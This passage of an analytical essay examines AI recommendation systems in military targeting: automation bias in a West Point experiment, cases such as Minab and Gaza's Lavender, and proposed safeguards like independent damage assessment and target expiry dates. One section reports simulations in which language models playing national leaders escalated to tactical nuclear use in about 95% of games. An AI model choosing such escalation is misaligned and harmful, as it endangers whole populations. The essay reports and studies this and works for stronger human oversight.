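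Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft with parts of the image hidden and seven or ten seconds to decide. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers said the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that the source was either well tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

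The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18% | 8% |

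The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so they understate how often wrong advice swayed people. The bottom row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Its margins of error run from 15% to 21% for the public and from 4% to 12% for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues find that algorithm aversion, their term for rejecting correct advice, is much more common than automation bias. But they counted everyone who did not switch answers as averse, and the number of trials suggests that this included people who had already given the right answer. Their figure of 44–45% therefore probably overstates how much people distrusted the machine.

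Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested, while testing hardly affected how often the public did. Kahn and colleagues think military education may have taught cadets to trust a system according to how well others have tested it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of answers right in practice, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing between two answers. The difference in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for every difference between American volunteers in 2025 and people in nine countries three years earlier.

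In the broader survey of 9,000 adults from which the public sample came, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. A short training course could therefore make officers trust a system too much.

A targeting office differs from the experiment in ways that probably make people defer more to the machine. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but a recommendation system usually presents its suggestion first. Participants could also check the advice against a picture, and no commander was waiting for them to approve a set number of aircraft. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Minab may have involved such an error, if reviewers took the lack of a warning to mean that the entry was still correct.

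Testimony from Gaza suggests stronger deference to machines. One soldier, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists*, had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and said the machine "did it coldly". He speaks only for himself, but he describes a wish to keep emotion out of killing, a motive that an aircraft quiz would not produce.

Writers disagree even about the standard historical example. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof blames automation bias, because the ship's combat system displayed the airliner with a fighter's symbol. Kahn and colleagues cite the same incident as an example of algorithm aversion, because the system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew overrode it.

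### Whether history supports the prediction

Lauren Gould, Marijn Hoijtink and Linde Arentze argue that targeting speeds up, human oversight shrinks and civilian harm grows as computers take over more of the process, according to Utrecht University's summary of their work. Their main evidence comes from Gaza. But the Israeli military loosened its limits on civilian deaths there at the start of the war, so the software cannot account for all of the increase in harm.

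William Thomas, a historian of operations research, objects to the way people write such histories. According to a review in Reviews in History of his book *Rational Action*, which covers 1940 to 1960, he finds two familiar stories in them: leaders ignore science and fail, or they trust it too much and fail. In both cases, writers start with a failure and choose episodes that explain it, which makes the history a "morality tale".

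Thomas finds that the analysts mostly worked within the military's own reasoning. In 1941 Patrick Blackett insisted that officers, not scientists, defined what counted as a more rational decision. In February 1942, two months before he disputed Cherwell's figures, Henry Tizard told a parliamentary committee that scientists had to work in partnership with decision-makers. After the war, researchers at RAND developed systems analysis, a method for comparing possible weapons, partly to find mistakes in officers' existing reasoning. On this account, the tools formalised what the military already did, so a recommendation system would mostly serve the aims its users already had.

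His warning about selection applies to bombing too. Suppose 100 campaigns used targeting tools and the tools increased the bombing in 20 of them. A historian who wrote about only ten of those 20 would find the effect every time, and a reader would expect it in the next war, although it occurred in only one campaign in five.

However, turning an existing practice into a formula can change what people do. Planners in South Vietnam already bombed places where the Viet Cong were strong, but rounding the hamlet grades led them to order extra strikes on hamlets that were almost identical to ones they spared. This result comes from comparing thousands of hamlets, so Thomas's objection does not weaken it much. The objection is stronger for Igloo White and the Chinese embassy bombing, which writers chose because they went wrong.

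### The case for better discrimination

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) lists the benefits that militaries hope for, including a clearer picture of the battlefield, faster information sharing and better-informed decisions. These benefits could reduce mistaken strikes. Crootof reports that researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could have caused both improvements, but the finding is still evidence against the idea that care for civilians must make a force less effective.

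Software could help with some of this work. A program that compares old and new satellite images could flag a new wall or playground beside a barracks. In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon told staff to use AI tools to reduce risks to civilians. If such tools halved misidentification and changed nothing else, harmful incidents per strike would fall by a quarter. Commanders could then order up to a third more strikes without increasing the total number of incidents.

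Recommendation systems could also leave better records. Maven moves each target across a screen through fixed stages. It could store who approved each stage, when, and which images they had opened. Investigators could then find out how long an officer spent on a target, provided someone kept the logs and gave them access.

Critics doubt that these benefits will survive in practice. The Lieber Institute's article observes that weapons can now land within metres of where they are aimed, but forces still misidentify targets. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) rejects comparing an accurate machine with an error-prone human, because the two produce the result together.

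A review that Kahn and colleagues cite gives some support to this objection. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and wary reviewers catch 90 of the mistakes, so 10 wrong strikes follow. A more accurate tool makes only 20 mistakes in the same number of recommendations, but reviewers who have learned to trust it catch only 8, so 12 wrong strikes follow. The more accurate tool would lead to fewer wrong strikes if reviewers caught more than half of its mistakes.

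*Testing the Limits* therefore calls for testing the systems under the conditions in which people use them. Testing the software alone in a laboratory would not show how many mistakes tired reviewers miss.

### The case that politics sets the scale

Other writers think the tool has little influence on how much bombing takes place. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes the choice to strike as legal, moral, political and strategic, and considers flawed intelligence a more likely cause of the Minab strike than AI. Jon Lindsay, who teaches at Georgia Tech, argues in a 2026 article on the university's website that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them.

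Kahn and colleagues take a similar view of Gaza. They think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, which contradicts the officers who told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each name. They also think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. In both accounts, people rather than the software chose that level.

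The sequence of events is the strongest evidence on this side. In Somalia, looser rules came nine months before Maven. In Gaza, the order allowing more civilian deaths came before officers could adopt Lavender's lists.

Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, traces the error to strategic bombing itself, which he defines as using air power against an enemy's homeland in the hope of winning the war. He cites Korea, where American bombing flattened cities but the war ended in a draw, and Vietnam, which the United States lost. In 2001 the Taliban held out through weeks of strategic bombing and fell only after aircraft began supporting fighters on the ground. In his view, AI cannot fix this, because finding targets faster and hitting them more accurately does not make a government give in.

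Arquilla praises the use of AI in Ukrainian drones that support troops, in aircraft maintenance and in supply. He also concedes that bombing contributed to Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo. The 1944 attacks on German oil did great damage, but Allied armies were advancing at the same time, so the attacks are consistent with his claim that bombing seldom wins a war by itself.

If he is right, the failure of a bombing campaign can cause escalation even without feedback through a targeting tool. Leaders who expect bombing to win may respond to its failure by ordering more, as American leaders did in Vietnam. A recommendation system would then prolong the campaign by always giving them more targets to hit.

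The two sides disagree about whether leaders would order less bombing if targets took more work to find. Leaders who know that software can fill a target list may write broader rules than they otherwise would, so the tool can influence the rules even before anyone uses it. A record of officials reasoning this way would be strong evidence, but none from Gaza or Iran is public.

### Simulations with language models

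Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had the language models Claude, Gemini and GPT 5.2 play 21 simulated crisis games. According to Arquilla, 95% of the games (about 20) included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% (about 16) reached threats of strategic nuclear attack.

These results don't apply to targeting systems, because the models played national leaders and chose whether to escalate, while a targeting system ranks places or people in a war that leaders have already begun. Payne's games measured nuclear threats and use, not whether bombing a district makes software recommend more bombing there. The results would be relevant if officials asked a language model whether to widen a war, but one would still need to know how often human players escalated in the same scenarios.

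### Proposed safeguards

The criticisms suggest several safeguards, most of which act between a tool's output and the strike.

A separate body would assess damage after each strike and before the tool's next output. In the database, its findings would replace the claims of the crews and staffs who carried out the strike. It would need its own analysts and a share of the satellites and aircraft that commanders want for finding new targets. Butt's 1941 study and the CIA's estimates of truck losses were early versions of this kind of assessment. Both corrected inflated claims, but neither Butt nor the CIA could make commanders bomb less.

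An expiry date would remove an entry from the target list unless someone had rechecked it recently. Baker reports that the school's entry in the database behind the Minab strike had not changed since at least 2013. On the invented list of 1,000 buildings in the previous section, 68 entries were wrong after seven years. Yearly checks that caught every change would keep the number to about ten. At four hours per check, a list of 10,000 places would need about 22 full-time analysts. The accounts of Minab mention no expiry date, and the idea seems untried there. Staff had reviewed the school without correcting its entry, so the rule would have to require new evidence as well as a renewed signature.

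A cap on strikes would prevent a longer target list from raising the total above a fixed number. The military would lose any useful strikes above the cap, and officers might treat the number as a quota to fill. Israel tried a related limit in October 2023, capping the number of civilians that all its strikes combined could endanger in a day, but dropped it after two days. In South Vietnam, quotas limited each commander's sorties, but the hamlet grades still influenced which villages aircraft bombed. President Johnson's halt to the bombing of North Vietnam freed aircraft for Laos, so a cap on strikes in one territory may move them to another.

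Militaries could also require officers to record their reasons for approving each target, which would make it harder to click through a list without considering each one. At five minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. Militaries already keep target files, but officers can fill them with stock phrases. The file that led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade looked as thorough as the others.

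A stricter version would copy the West Point experiment and have analysts record their own judgement before they see the tool's. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best defences against automation bias make people verify advice independently. The same research found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Independent judgement would take up much of the time the software saves.

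Baker's argument implies that reviewers should have protected time to dissent. Planned strikes would wait for a fixed period, during which named reviewers could object without risk to their careers. The wait would not necessarily reduce the number of strikes, because staff could still process a longer queue of targets at the same rate. However, it would require more staff, and strikes would rely on older information. Moving targets would need an exemption, which commanders could apply too broadly. The British-led shifts in Iraq informally provided a similar safeguard.

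Published data on tool use would let legislatures and researchers see whether a loop existed and press for tighter limits, though it would not break the loop by itself. Useful figures would include the number of recommendations, rejections and strikes each month, the typical review time, and the share of strikes that later proved mistaken. An enemy might learn something from these figures, but less if they were released as totals a year late. The United States has published no such series for Maven, and Chatham House found it unclear exactly how the military was using the system in Iran. Economists could measure the loop in South Vietnam only because the computer tapes survived, and they did so more than 40 years after the bombing.

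Crootof also proposes compensating civilians whom militaries harm by accident. Existing law does not guarantee them payment, even when a court finds a war crime. Compensation would create balancing feedback, because each mistake would cost the government money. She thinks careless leaders would find it harder to undermine than the offices that Hegseth closed. But payments much smaller than the price of the missile would give a military little reason to slow down.
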